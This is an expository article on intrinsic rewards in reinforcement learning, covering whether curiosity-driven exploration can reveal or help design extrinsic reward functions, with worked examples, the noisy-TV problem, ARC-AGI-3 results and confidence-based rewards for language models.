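# Using intrinsic rewards to design or infer extrinsic reward functions in environments that give no reward

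## Rewards, intrinsic rewards and environments without a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a program that plays a video game, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In most applications, an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward to encode a goal, such as scoring points in a game or walking a long distance. Many environments have no such rule. A simulated house, for example, lets an agent move about and observe the consequences but gives it no reward. For these environments, researchers have devised intrinsic rewards, which an agent can compute from its own experience, such as a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state. An agent with such a bonus explores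 and often learns skills along the way. It is less settled whether this exploration can also help anyone arrive at an extrinsic reward function, which measures success at a task people care about. The answer depends largely on where the information about the task comes from.

### The basic vocabulary

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as $\langle S, A, P, r\rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

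A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, either one action for each state or a probability distribution over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. An optimal policy reaches the highest possible value, $V^*(s)$, in every state. Regret is the reward an agent loses, while learning, compared with always acting optimally. Over $K$ episodes that start in $s_0$, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, it comes to

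$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0) \right].$$

In a small example, an agent starts each episode in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right. A step into the wall leaves it where it is. Stepping into cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. A reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called sparse. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy walks right four times and receives the reward of 1 on the fourth step, so $V^*(\text{cell 1}) = 0.9^3 = 0.729$. An agent that wastes two steps on the way gets $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$, which adds about 0.139 to its regret. An agent that paces near the wall for ten episodes, each ended by a time limit, has a regret of 7.29. It has also learned nothing about how to improve, because every reward it received was zero.

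Removing $r$ leaves $\langle S, A, P\rangle$, a reward-free environment. The agent can still move and can learn the layout perfectly, but value, optimality and regret are now undefined because their definitions all contain $r$. The agent also can't infer $r$ from the layout. A corridor whose designer wanted the agent in cell 5 looks the same to the agent as one whose designer wanted it in cell 3, provided that episodes end at the same points in both. Amin and colleagues use "reward-free exploration" more broadly, for any method that ignores extrinsic reward when choosing how to explore, even if the environment provides one.

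### Where extrinsic reward stops and intrinsic reward starts

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards comes from psychology. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) contrasts behaviour aimed at an externally supplied reward, such as a prize or a high grade, with behaviour that people engage in for its own sake. The term "intrinsically motivated" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward. For an artificial agent, an extrinsic reward measures how well it does the task its designers care about. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own observations and learning, without reference to a task.

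This definition is usable but imprecise. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards "a murky and controversial subject" and conclude that it is one of degree. A reward is more extrinsic the more directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success or, for a machine, on the fitness measure its designer uses to compare reward functions. The difference cannot be whether the reward comes from outside or inside the agent, because in the formal framework every reward reaches the learning algorithm from a component called the critic, and the algorithm runs the same way whatever the critic computes. In an animal the critic is part of the nervous system, so all reward signals arise within the body. The standard examples don't fit an outside/inside division either, since food is the textbook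 extrinsic reward but its value depends on how hungry the animal is, and the puzzles that held the monkeys' interest were external objects.

For engineering purposes, it is probably more useful to look at what goes into the reward function. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest comes from comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". The two tests usually agree.

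A survival bonus of +1 for every step on which the episode continues looks intrinsic because it requires no knowledge of any task, but its effect depends on how episodes end. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that this bonus is enough for a high score in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, because longer games score higher. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments for reward learning, isolates the effect with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. It does best to stay if all rewards are +1 and to leave if all are −1. The constant favours one choice over the other only because the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation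 Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces this bias in algorithms that learn by imitating an expert. In the five-cell corridor, −1 per step sends the agent straight to cell 5, as the designer's own reward does, while +1 per step keeps it away from cell 5 for good. The designer encoded the goal in the rule for ending episodes, so a constant reward of the right sign is enough to make the agent pursue it.

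The end-of-episode signal leaks the same information, even without a bonus. If the return stops at "game over", an agent that dies loses any novelty it could still have found, so a curious agent learns to stay alive because of a rule the designer built into the game. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal and let the return continue across deaths, which made death one more transition. Their agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. This remaining information is in the transitions themselves, so no choice of reward function will remove it.

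A game score displayed on the screen is harder to classify. An increase in the score is a new pattern of pixels, and a bonus for new patterns will respond to it. *Mega-Reward* (2019), a study of Atari agents that learn from intrinsic reward alone, masked the score for this reason. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives some evidence of how readily a network exploits the digits, though the evidence is indirect because the study examined supervised models that predict a game's reward from its images, with no curiosity bonus. The model for Seaquest relied on the score display, and its output became noisy when the experimenters removed the digits. Removing them did not affect the model for Breakout, which relied on the ball instead because Breakout updates its display one step too late to help with the prediction. By Belikov's test, a bonus that responds to the digits is intrinsic,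 since the agent observes them. By the survey's test, it is intrinsic if it rewards any unfamiliar pixels and extrinsic if it treats the digits as points. Under either test, an unmasked score gives the agent information about the task in an environment that nominally has no reward, so a report that an agent found a goal without reward should specify how episodes ended and what was on the screen.

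### The main intrinsic rewards

Designers commonly add an intrinsic reward $i_t$ to the extrinsic reward $e_t$, so that the agent maximises the sum $r_t = e_t + i_t$. In a reward-free environment, the agent maximises $i_t$ alone. The bonuses below can change which policy is optimal, unlike potential-based shaping, which adds reward in a way that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

**Visit counts.** The oldest idea is to pay for rarely visited states. A common form of the bonus is

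$$i(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far and $\beta$ sets the scale. The agent heads for the least-visited places it can reach, and its interest in each fades with every visit. In large environments this breaks down, because almost no state ever occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model that assigns a probability to each observation, and compare the probability $\rho$ of an observation before the model learns from it with the probability $\rho'$ afterwards. If the two behave like real frequencies, $\rho = \hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho' = (\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, and solving for the count gives

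$$\hat N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

An observation whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 therefore counts as seen 1.94 times, even if that exact image never appeared before.

**Forward-model prediction error.** The agent can also train a model $f$ to predict the result of its own actions and collect the model's error as reward:

$$i_t = \lVert f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

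where $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, and $\phi$ turns an observation into a shorter list of features. The agent seeks out transitions that it cannot yet predict, either because it has seldom been there or because the dynamics are complicated. Unfortunately it also seeks out noise. If a television in the environment shows random static, the error never falls and the agent may stay in front of it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Their remedy is to learn $\phi$ by training a network to guess, from two successive observations, which action the agent took. Leaves do not help with that guess, so the features have no reason to represent them. The remedy does not extend to noise that the agent itself sets off, such as a television that changes to a random channel at the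 press of a button.

**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, keep the idea of prediction error and change what the agent predicts. They fix a neural network $f$ with random weights and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output on the observations the agent encounters:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

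The target is a fixed function of the current observation, so randomness in the transitions no longer makes the prediction impossible. The remaining error mostly measures how little the second network has been trained on similar observations, and the agent moves towards observations unlike its past ones. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the error on a digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit grew. However, the second network may come to generalise so well that the signal disappears, as *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes.

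**Information gain.** Here the agent holds a probability distribution over possible models $\theta$ of the dynamics, and its reward is the amount by which a new observation shifts that distribution. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, write it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$i_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \xi_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Vert\, p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\,\big],$$

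with $\xi_t$ the history up to time $t$. The agent performs something like experiments. A coin toss pays while the agent is still learning the odds and stops paying afterwards, although the outcome is as unpredictable as ever. The exact calculation is usually intractable, and *VIME* approximates it with a neural network that keeps a distribution over its own weights. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a related information gain over models of which states occur, the gain never exceeds $1/\hat N$. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ should thus make an agent explore at least as much.

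**Empowerment.** This reward concerns control, where the previous ones concern knowledge. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the empowerment of a state as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\, I^{\omega}(\mathbf{a};\, s' \mid s),$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is a sequence of $K$ actions, $s'$ the state in which it ends, and $\omega$ a distribution over such sequences. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the choice of actions reveals about the final state. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) gives the equivalent reading in terms of communication: empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later observations. In Belikov's example, a cell on a grid with four moves to four different neighbours has an empowerment of 2 bits for $K=1$.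 The agent drifts towards positions from which it can reliably reach many different states. In the corridor cells 1 to 4 are worth 1 bit each and cell 5, where the episode is over, is worth nothing, so an agent in search of empowerment would avoid the very cell that the designer had in mind.

**Skill diversity.** Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train many behaviours at once. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill label $z$ at random and acts on it throughout, while a classifier $q$ tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The reward is

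$$i(s,z) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing $z$. With six equally likely skills, a state that gives the skill away completely pays $\log 6 \approx 1.79$, and a state that leaves the classifier guessing at chance pays nothing. Each skill therefore claims its own part of the state space. A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line, and nothing in the formula favours a straight line over a curve.

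### What it could mean to recover a reward

Burda and colleagues wrote that the wider goal of their large-scale study was to use many environments without engineered rewards "to improve performance on a task of interest". This is attractive because simulators without rewards are plentiful, whereas writing a good reward by hand for every environment is slow and error-prone. But none of the six formulas contains a term for the task of interest. For a given intrinsic reward and dynamics $P$, the agent will gather the same data, apart from chance variation, whichever extrinsic reward $r$ the designers have in mind. The data therefore provide no evidence for one candidate $r$ over another. For example, an agent that has thoroughly explored the corridor knows the quickest way to every cell but has no grounds for choosing which cell to go to.

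The argument assumes that the environment is unrelated to $r$. Video games violate this assumption because their designers arrange the levels around the score, and curious agents do collect points in many of them. There is no general reason to expect the same of a warehouse or a chemistry simulator. Outside games, information about $r$ has to come from some other source, and "recovering a reward" can refer to three tasks that use different sources.

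Reward inference from behaviour starts with a demonstrator that already pursues some goal. An observer watches the demonstrator and estimates the reward function that would explain its actions. This is usually called inverse reinforcement learning when the observer assumes that the actions are close to optimal. The estimate can be right or wrong because the demonstrator has an actual goal, and its choices are evidence of that goal. If the demonstrator is driven by curiosity, however, even a correct estimate may be uninteresting. For example, if an agent visits every cell of the corridor because it receives a novelty bonus, a correct inference recovers that bonus, in which cell 5 has no special role.

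Labelling does not require a demonstrator with a goal. The agent first explores and stores its transitions, then a person or a program assigns rewards to them, such as 1 for each step into cell 5 and 0 for every other step. If the data cover enough of the environment, a learning algorithm can then compute a policy from them without further exploration. All the information about the goal comes from the labeller. Exploration determines which goals the data can be used for, because if the agent never entered cell 5, no stored transition would receive a reward of 1.

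In reward design, there may be no existing reward function to infer. A designer writes a new function, or has a program search through candidates, and judges each by the behaviour of an agent that learns from it. The designer must supply the standard for judging that behaviour, and this standard contains the information about the goal. Several functions can meet the same standard. In the corridor, +1 for reaching cell 5 and −1 for every step lead to the same walk, so a designer who looks only at the finished policy has no basis for preferring either. A designer who also considers learning time might well choose −1 per step, because it gives the agent something to learn from before it first reaches the end.

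## What a purely curious agent can reveal about a goal

None of the common intrinsic rewards contains a term for the task, which suggests that nobody can infer the task by watching an agent that follows one. A short argument makes this precise and identifies the one way an observer can still get information about the goal.

### The information argument

Let $R$ be the extrinsic reward function the designers have in mind, $P$ the dynamics of the environment, and $\tau$ a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw and did. $P$ covers everything the environment does: where episodes start, how actions change the state, what appears on the screen and when an episode ends. The argument has three premises.

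1. The agent chooses its actions using only its past observations, its intrinsic rewards and random numbers.
2. It computes its intrinsic rewards from the same observations and from its own learning.
3. The environment generates each observation from $P$ and the agent's actions.

$R$ appears in none of these steps. For a given $P$, a different $R$ therefore leaves the probability of every trajectory unchanged, so $p(\tau \mid R, P) = p(\tau \mid P)$. Bayes' rule then gives

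$$p(R \mid \tau, P) = \frac{p(\tau \mid R, P)\, p(R \mid P)}{p(\tau \mid P)} = p(R \mid P).$$

Watching a purely curious agent should not change an observer's beliefs about $R$ if the observer already knows the dynamics. Suppose the observer thinks the designer of the five-cell corridor is equally likely to want the agent in cell 3 or in cell 5. An agent driven only by a novelty bonus takes any particular walk with the same probability in both cases, so the odds stay even however long it walks.

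The first two premises can be false without anyone noticing. A researcher has used $R$ to select the trajectories if they train twenty curious agents and keep the one with the highest game score, or if they adjust the size of the bonus until the score goes up.

Even when the premises hold, $p(R \mid P)$ on the right-hand side need not be flat, because people build environments for a purpose. Suppose that designers who want the agent in cell 5 put a door in front of it nine times out of ten, while designers who want it in cell 3 do so one time in ten. An observer who learns that there is a door should now be 90% confident in cell 5. A curious agent may well be the one to find the door, but a floor plan would have done just as well. In the language of information theory, the trajectory depends on $R$ only through $P$, so

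$$I(R; \tau) \le I(R; P).$$

In the example, the presence or absence of a door gives about 0.53 bits of information about the goal, but identifying the goal takes 1 bit. No amount of exploration will supply the rest. The observer also has to know that designers tend to put doors in front of goals, and the agent's bonus does not contain that knowledge. An observer can therefore appear to recover a goal from curiosity only if the environment's design is related to its purpose and the observer knows how.

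### Fifty-four environments without a score

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested how strong the link is in practice by training agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents learned from pixels and received neither a score nor an end-of-episode signal. The experimenters recorded the score separately to measure what the agents had learned.

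"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compares curious agents that predict their next observation using different features. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one frame to the next. Random features come from a network whose weights stay fixed after random initialisation. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error.

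Leaving out the end-of-episode signal was essential to this result, because with the signal, an agent can lose a lot of future bonus by dying. An agent that collects an average bonus of $\bar\imath$ per step can expect about $\bar\imath/(1-\gamma)$ in total if it stays alive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would lose the equivalent of 100 steps of bonus if death ended the return. It would therefore learn to survive in any game, and surviving earns points in many games. Without the signal, a good score is better evidence about the game's layout and depends less on the designers' rule for when the game is over.

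Burda and colleagues attribute the curious agents' good scores to game designers, who guide players through a space and tend to reward them for getting somewhere new. In Breakout, for example, every brick that disappears scores points and leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. In Super Mario Bros., the unseen part of a level lies toward its exit. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a curious Mario agent found 11 levels, discovered secret rooms and defeated bosses.

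This explanation is plausible, but the study does not isolate it, because the experimenters never moved the points while keeping the rest of a game the same. Part of the effect probably has a simpler cause. A curious agent covers more ground than a random one, so it will collect more points wherever points are mostly positive, even if the designers scattered them arbitrarily. A random agent is also an easy baseline to beat.

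In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score in these games may have little to do with exploration, or that the agent may explore inefficiently. In Pong, the agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, which indicates that it had learned to prolong rallies instead of winning them. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator reached a limit and began cycling through background colours. A simulated four-legged robot developed something like a walk, but it had no incentive to walk along the track, which is what its extrinsic reward measures.

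Someone who inferred each game's goal from the curious agents' behaviour, without ever seeing the scores, would conclude that Breakout is about keeping the ball in play and breaking bricks, which is roughly right. They would also conclude that Pong is about long rallies, which is wrong, and nothing in the agents' behaviour would show them which inference was correct. A curious agent that scores well has therefore not recovered a reward function. The experimenters know that its behaviour matches the goal because they already had the score.

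### Comparing curiosity with scores and with people

A comparison with random play gives only a yes or a no for each game. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) measured how closely several intrinsic objectives track the score. Matusch and colleagues recorded the lifetime experience of seven kinds of agent and computed every objective afterwards on the same recordings, rather than training a new agent on each objective. The seven were a standard reward-maximising agent, two curious agents each trained with and without the score, a random agent and one that did nothing. The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames each, and five of the seven also played a tree-chopping task in Minecraft. To make counting possible, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels.

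The three objectives were input entropy (how evenly the agent spreads its time over many different images), information gain and empowerment. The comparison also included similarity to human players, which is the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people encountered, divided by the number that either encountered. The correlations across the 26 combinations of agent and environment were as follows.

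| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that input entropy accounts for a little under 30% of the variation in task reward. That correlation is an average, and the results differed widely between games. The three correlations with task reward lay between 0.48 and 0.91 in Breakout, and between 0.00 and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that requires long-term planning. With at most seven agents per game, these figures are only suggestive. The agent with the highest input entropy in Montezuma's Revenge had trained on novelty alone, and it earned about a twentieth as much reward as the same type of agent trained on novelty and score together. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy,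 apparently because swinging the camera produces many different images.

The high correlations with human similarity are hard to interpret. Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what instructions the human players received, so the players may have been trying to maximize the score. The measure also compares only which images appeared, ignoring how the humans or agents responded to them. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on every objective, which probably raised all the correlations. Most importantly for reward inference, researchers can calculate the correlation with task reward only in environments that already have a task reward. In a new environment without a score, they can't tell from the agent's entropy whether it resembles Breakout or Montezuma's Revenge.

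*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) removes the doubt about instructions, because its players heard nothing about an objective and saw no score. The 26 children and 24 adults watched a video about the buttons and played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The researchers then counted how many of the game's "achievements", such as collecting wood or making a tool, each player had unlocked. For comparison, they trained two curious agents for a million steps each, and a third agent on a reward for the achievements themselves.

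Adults beat both curious agents on every measure of exploration. The agent rewarded for achievements did better than the curious agents on most measures and matched the adults on the average number of achievements per episode. All three agents used the same learning algorithm, so the advantage over the curious agents shows how much the information in the extrinsic reward helped. The achievements are also a favourable test for curiosity because they mark every meaningful change a player can make. A player who tries everything will unlock them, even without aiming to.

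Among the human players, input entropy and empowerment rose with exploration success, but information gain did not, possibly because a player can gain a lot of information, as the study measures it, by trying every button in every situation, even though most buttons do nothing. An earlier version of the work, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023), reported that the information-theoretic objectives correlated consistently with exploration success. Matusch and colleagues had ranked information gain above empowerment. The ranking evidently depends on how researchers define the quantities and group the states, so these studies offer little basis for choosing one intrinsic reward as the best proxy for human goals.

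The players also had knowledge that the agents lacked, so it would be a mistake to treat their sessions as curiosity without prior information about goals. Among the children, 92% had played video games before and 77% had played Minecraft; among the adults, 79% had played video games and 54% had played Minecraft. Crafter shows food, water and energy levels at the bottom of the screen, and a person who has seen such displays elsewhere will guess that these levels should not run out. Some players also set themselves goals aloud, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements (a rank correlation of 0.8), but the sample is tiny and talkative children may simply have been more engaged.

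### The noisy television

So far the environment has helped the curious agent or been neutral. It can also mislead it. The best-known case is the noisy-TV problem, named after the television whose random static can keep a curious agent in front of it. The arithmetic is simple. If $Y$ is the next observation in the agent's feature space and $f$ its prediction, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

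$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f - Y \rVert^2 = \lVert f - \mathbb{E}[Y] \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - \mathbb{E}[Y] \rVert^2.$$

Learning drives the first part towards zero. The second part is the variance of the outcome, which no model can reduce. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the error always stays at 0.25. If a door always opens the same way, the error soon vanishes. Burda and colleagues add that error can also persist in an environment that isn't truly random if the model is weak, the learning algorithm is poor or a relevant fact is hidden from the agent.

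They saw no sign of the problem in their games, so they built a test. The agent starts in the first room of a nine-room maze and receives a reward only in the last, which an agent without curiosity never reached. They added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switches it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning in agents trained on the goal reward plus curiosity, with both inverse-dynamics and random features. Some of these agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. Even the inverse-dynamics features could not screen out this noise, because the agent itself causes it.

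The television is worse than an uninformative environment for inferring a goal from behaviour, because it can mislead the observer. An agent that returns to the same spot thousands of times seems to have a goal there. An observer who assumed it did would infer a reward for watching television, even though the maze's designers wanted the agent to reach the ninth room.

Most remedies try to reward only the part of the surprise that learning can remove. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, gave agents a reward for how far a new observation shifts their estimate of the hidden variables behind it. In their mazes, random observations held back agents that sought prediction errors, while agents with the new reward were more resilient. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free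 Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, go further and penalise the randomness that remains. Their target for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$U(s,a) = I_{s,a} - \lambda H_{s,a}.$$

Here $I_{s,a}$ is the information the agent expects to gain about the dynamics from the next state, given what it has seen so far. $H_{s,a}$ is the uncertainty about the next state that would remain if the agent knew the dynamics exactly, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $H_{s,a}$.

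Suppose a television shows one of two pictures, with unknown odds. If all odds are equally plausible, the first look provides 0.28 bits of information and leaves 0.72 bits of irreducible uncertainty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent's reward is about 0.21. Once the agent has learned that the odds are even, another look provides no information and the irreducible uncertainty is a full bit. The reward is then −0.1, so the agent leaves. A pure information-gain reward would instead fall to zero, leaving the agent indifferent between staying and leaving.

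Estimating these quantities is difficult. Furutanpey and Dustdar first considered using disagreement among several networks to measure how much was left to learn, but the networks converged and their disagreement was near $10^{-7}$. The version they ran uses visit counts instead. It also suspends the penalty where the next few steps are still expected to lead to something new, so that the agent can get through a noisy passage to what lies beyond it. They tested it on two ten-by-ten grids, one with randomly moving butterflies and one with a static maze, and left detailed comparisons with other methods to a later study.

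Fully solving the noisy-television problem would remove only one source of misleading behaviour. The agent would still have no information about which of the remaining places matters. The penalty also makes the agent prefer calm states to random ones once it has learned the dynamics. The designer chooses this preference by setting $\lambda$, and it may or may not suit the task.

### Games without instructions

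In one recent case, ARC-AGI-3, solvers are very good at working out the goal of an unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click. No text explains the controls, the rules or the aim, so the solver has to try actions, watch what changes and form hypotheses. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual interface for models that play these games, lists what a player needs to infer: the roles of objects, the rules by which they change, any hidden state and the possible goals.

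When the benchmark launched, the best AI models could hardly play. They received a fixed prompt and no harness (software that manages a model's memory or gives it tools). On the semi-private set, 55 games the foundation reserves for testing models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. Each level's score is the square of the human baseline's action count divided by the model's, so a model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, but a model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would still have scored 6.7%, so the launch models failed even at the tutorial levels.

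Two months later, little had changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same set. Scores jumped in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

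In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) specifies that it used the provider adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

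Both harnesses give the model everything it needs to solve each game, so the gap of about 30 points in November reflects how well the model retains and uses what it has learned. With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. To solve levels in so few actions, the model must form a good idea of the goal early and act on it, rather than find the winning moves by chance.

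This is consistent with the information argument, because the solver gets information about the goal from several sources. The launch prompt told the model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The solver advances to the next level when it meets the winning condition, and this advance works as a sparse reward. The first level is deliberately easy so that the solver can learn the basic pattern without words, and what it learns carries over to later levels. ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't meet the definition used for reward-free environments, although a solver has to act for some time before it receives any feedback.

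The way the games were selected strengthens the link further. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, admitted it only if at least two of them completed every level, and otherwise sent it back to its developers. A game whose purpose nobody could guess from its appearance and behaviour therefore never entered the benchmark. In the information argument's notation, the foundation picked environments for which $p(R \mid P)$ is concentrated on the correct $R$, at least for a human observer.

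Such an observer already knows a lot. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They relied on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Language models have also learned from a huge amount of human writing, which presumably includes many descriptions of how games work. A model may also have trained on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used their number code for colours in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

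Programs without such knowledge show how far exploration alone can get. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture and favoured those actions, which is close to a curiosity reward. It scored 12.58%. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, used no learning. Their program maps the states it has visited and systematically tries untested actions. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games. The preview and the later tests used different games, so their scores are not directly comparable. Both programs rely on the game to signal a win. If the level did not advance, the systematic explorer would pass through the winning state and keep searching, because its map does not distinguish that state from the others.

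GPT-6 Astra might recognise the winning state of a well-designed puzzle even without being told it had won, because it has some idea of what the goal of a puzzle usually is. It is unclear how well that would work outside designed games. ARC Prize notes that the benchmark's mechanics are deterministic and its goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. The same equipment in a simulated chemistry laboratory could be used to make a medicine, a dye or an explosive, so a solver that understood every reaction would still need to be told which one its owners wanted.

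## Internal confidence as a reward for language models

The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had a lot of prior knowledge about games. A language model that answers mathematics questions has a similar advantage because it was trained on a huge amount of text, including many correct solutions. This makes mathematics a more favourable setting than a maze for testing whether an internal signal can replace a missing external one.

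The usual external signal is an answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Several groups have removed the key and rewarded the model for its confidence instead. The question still states the task, so the model lacks only a way to check its answer. The information argument applies here too. Changing the key would not change the training, so whatever the model learns about correct answers must come from its earlier training or from the questions.

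### Three measures of confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. The model answers each question $N$ times and treats the most common answer $\hat a$ as if it were correct. A response $y$ receives

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is } \hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

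Other methods use the model's probabilities directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing token $t$ from a distribution $p_t$ over its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It rewards self-certainty, the average distance of these distributions from the uniform distribution $U$:

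$$r(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t),$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. Low-entropy rewards use the entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split of probability gives a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy reward of −0.69. A 90/10 split gives 0.51 and −0.33, so both rewards are higher when the model is more confident.

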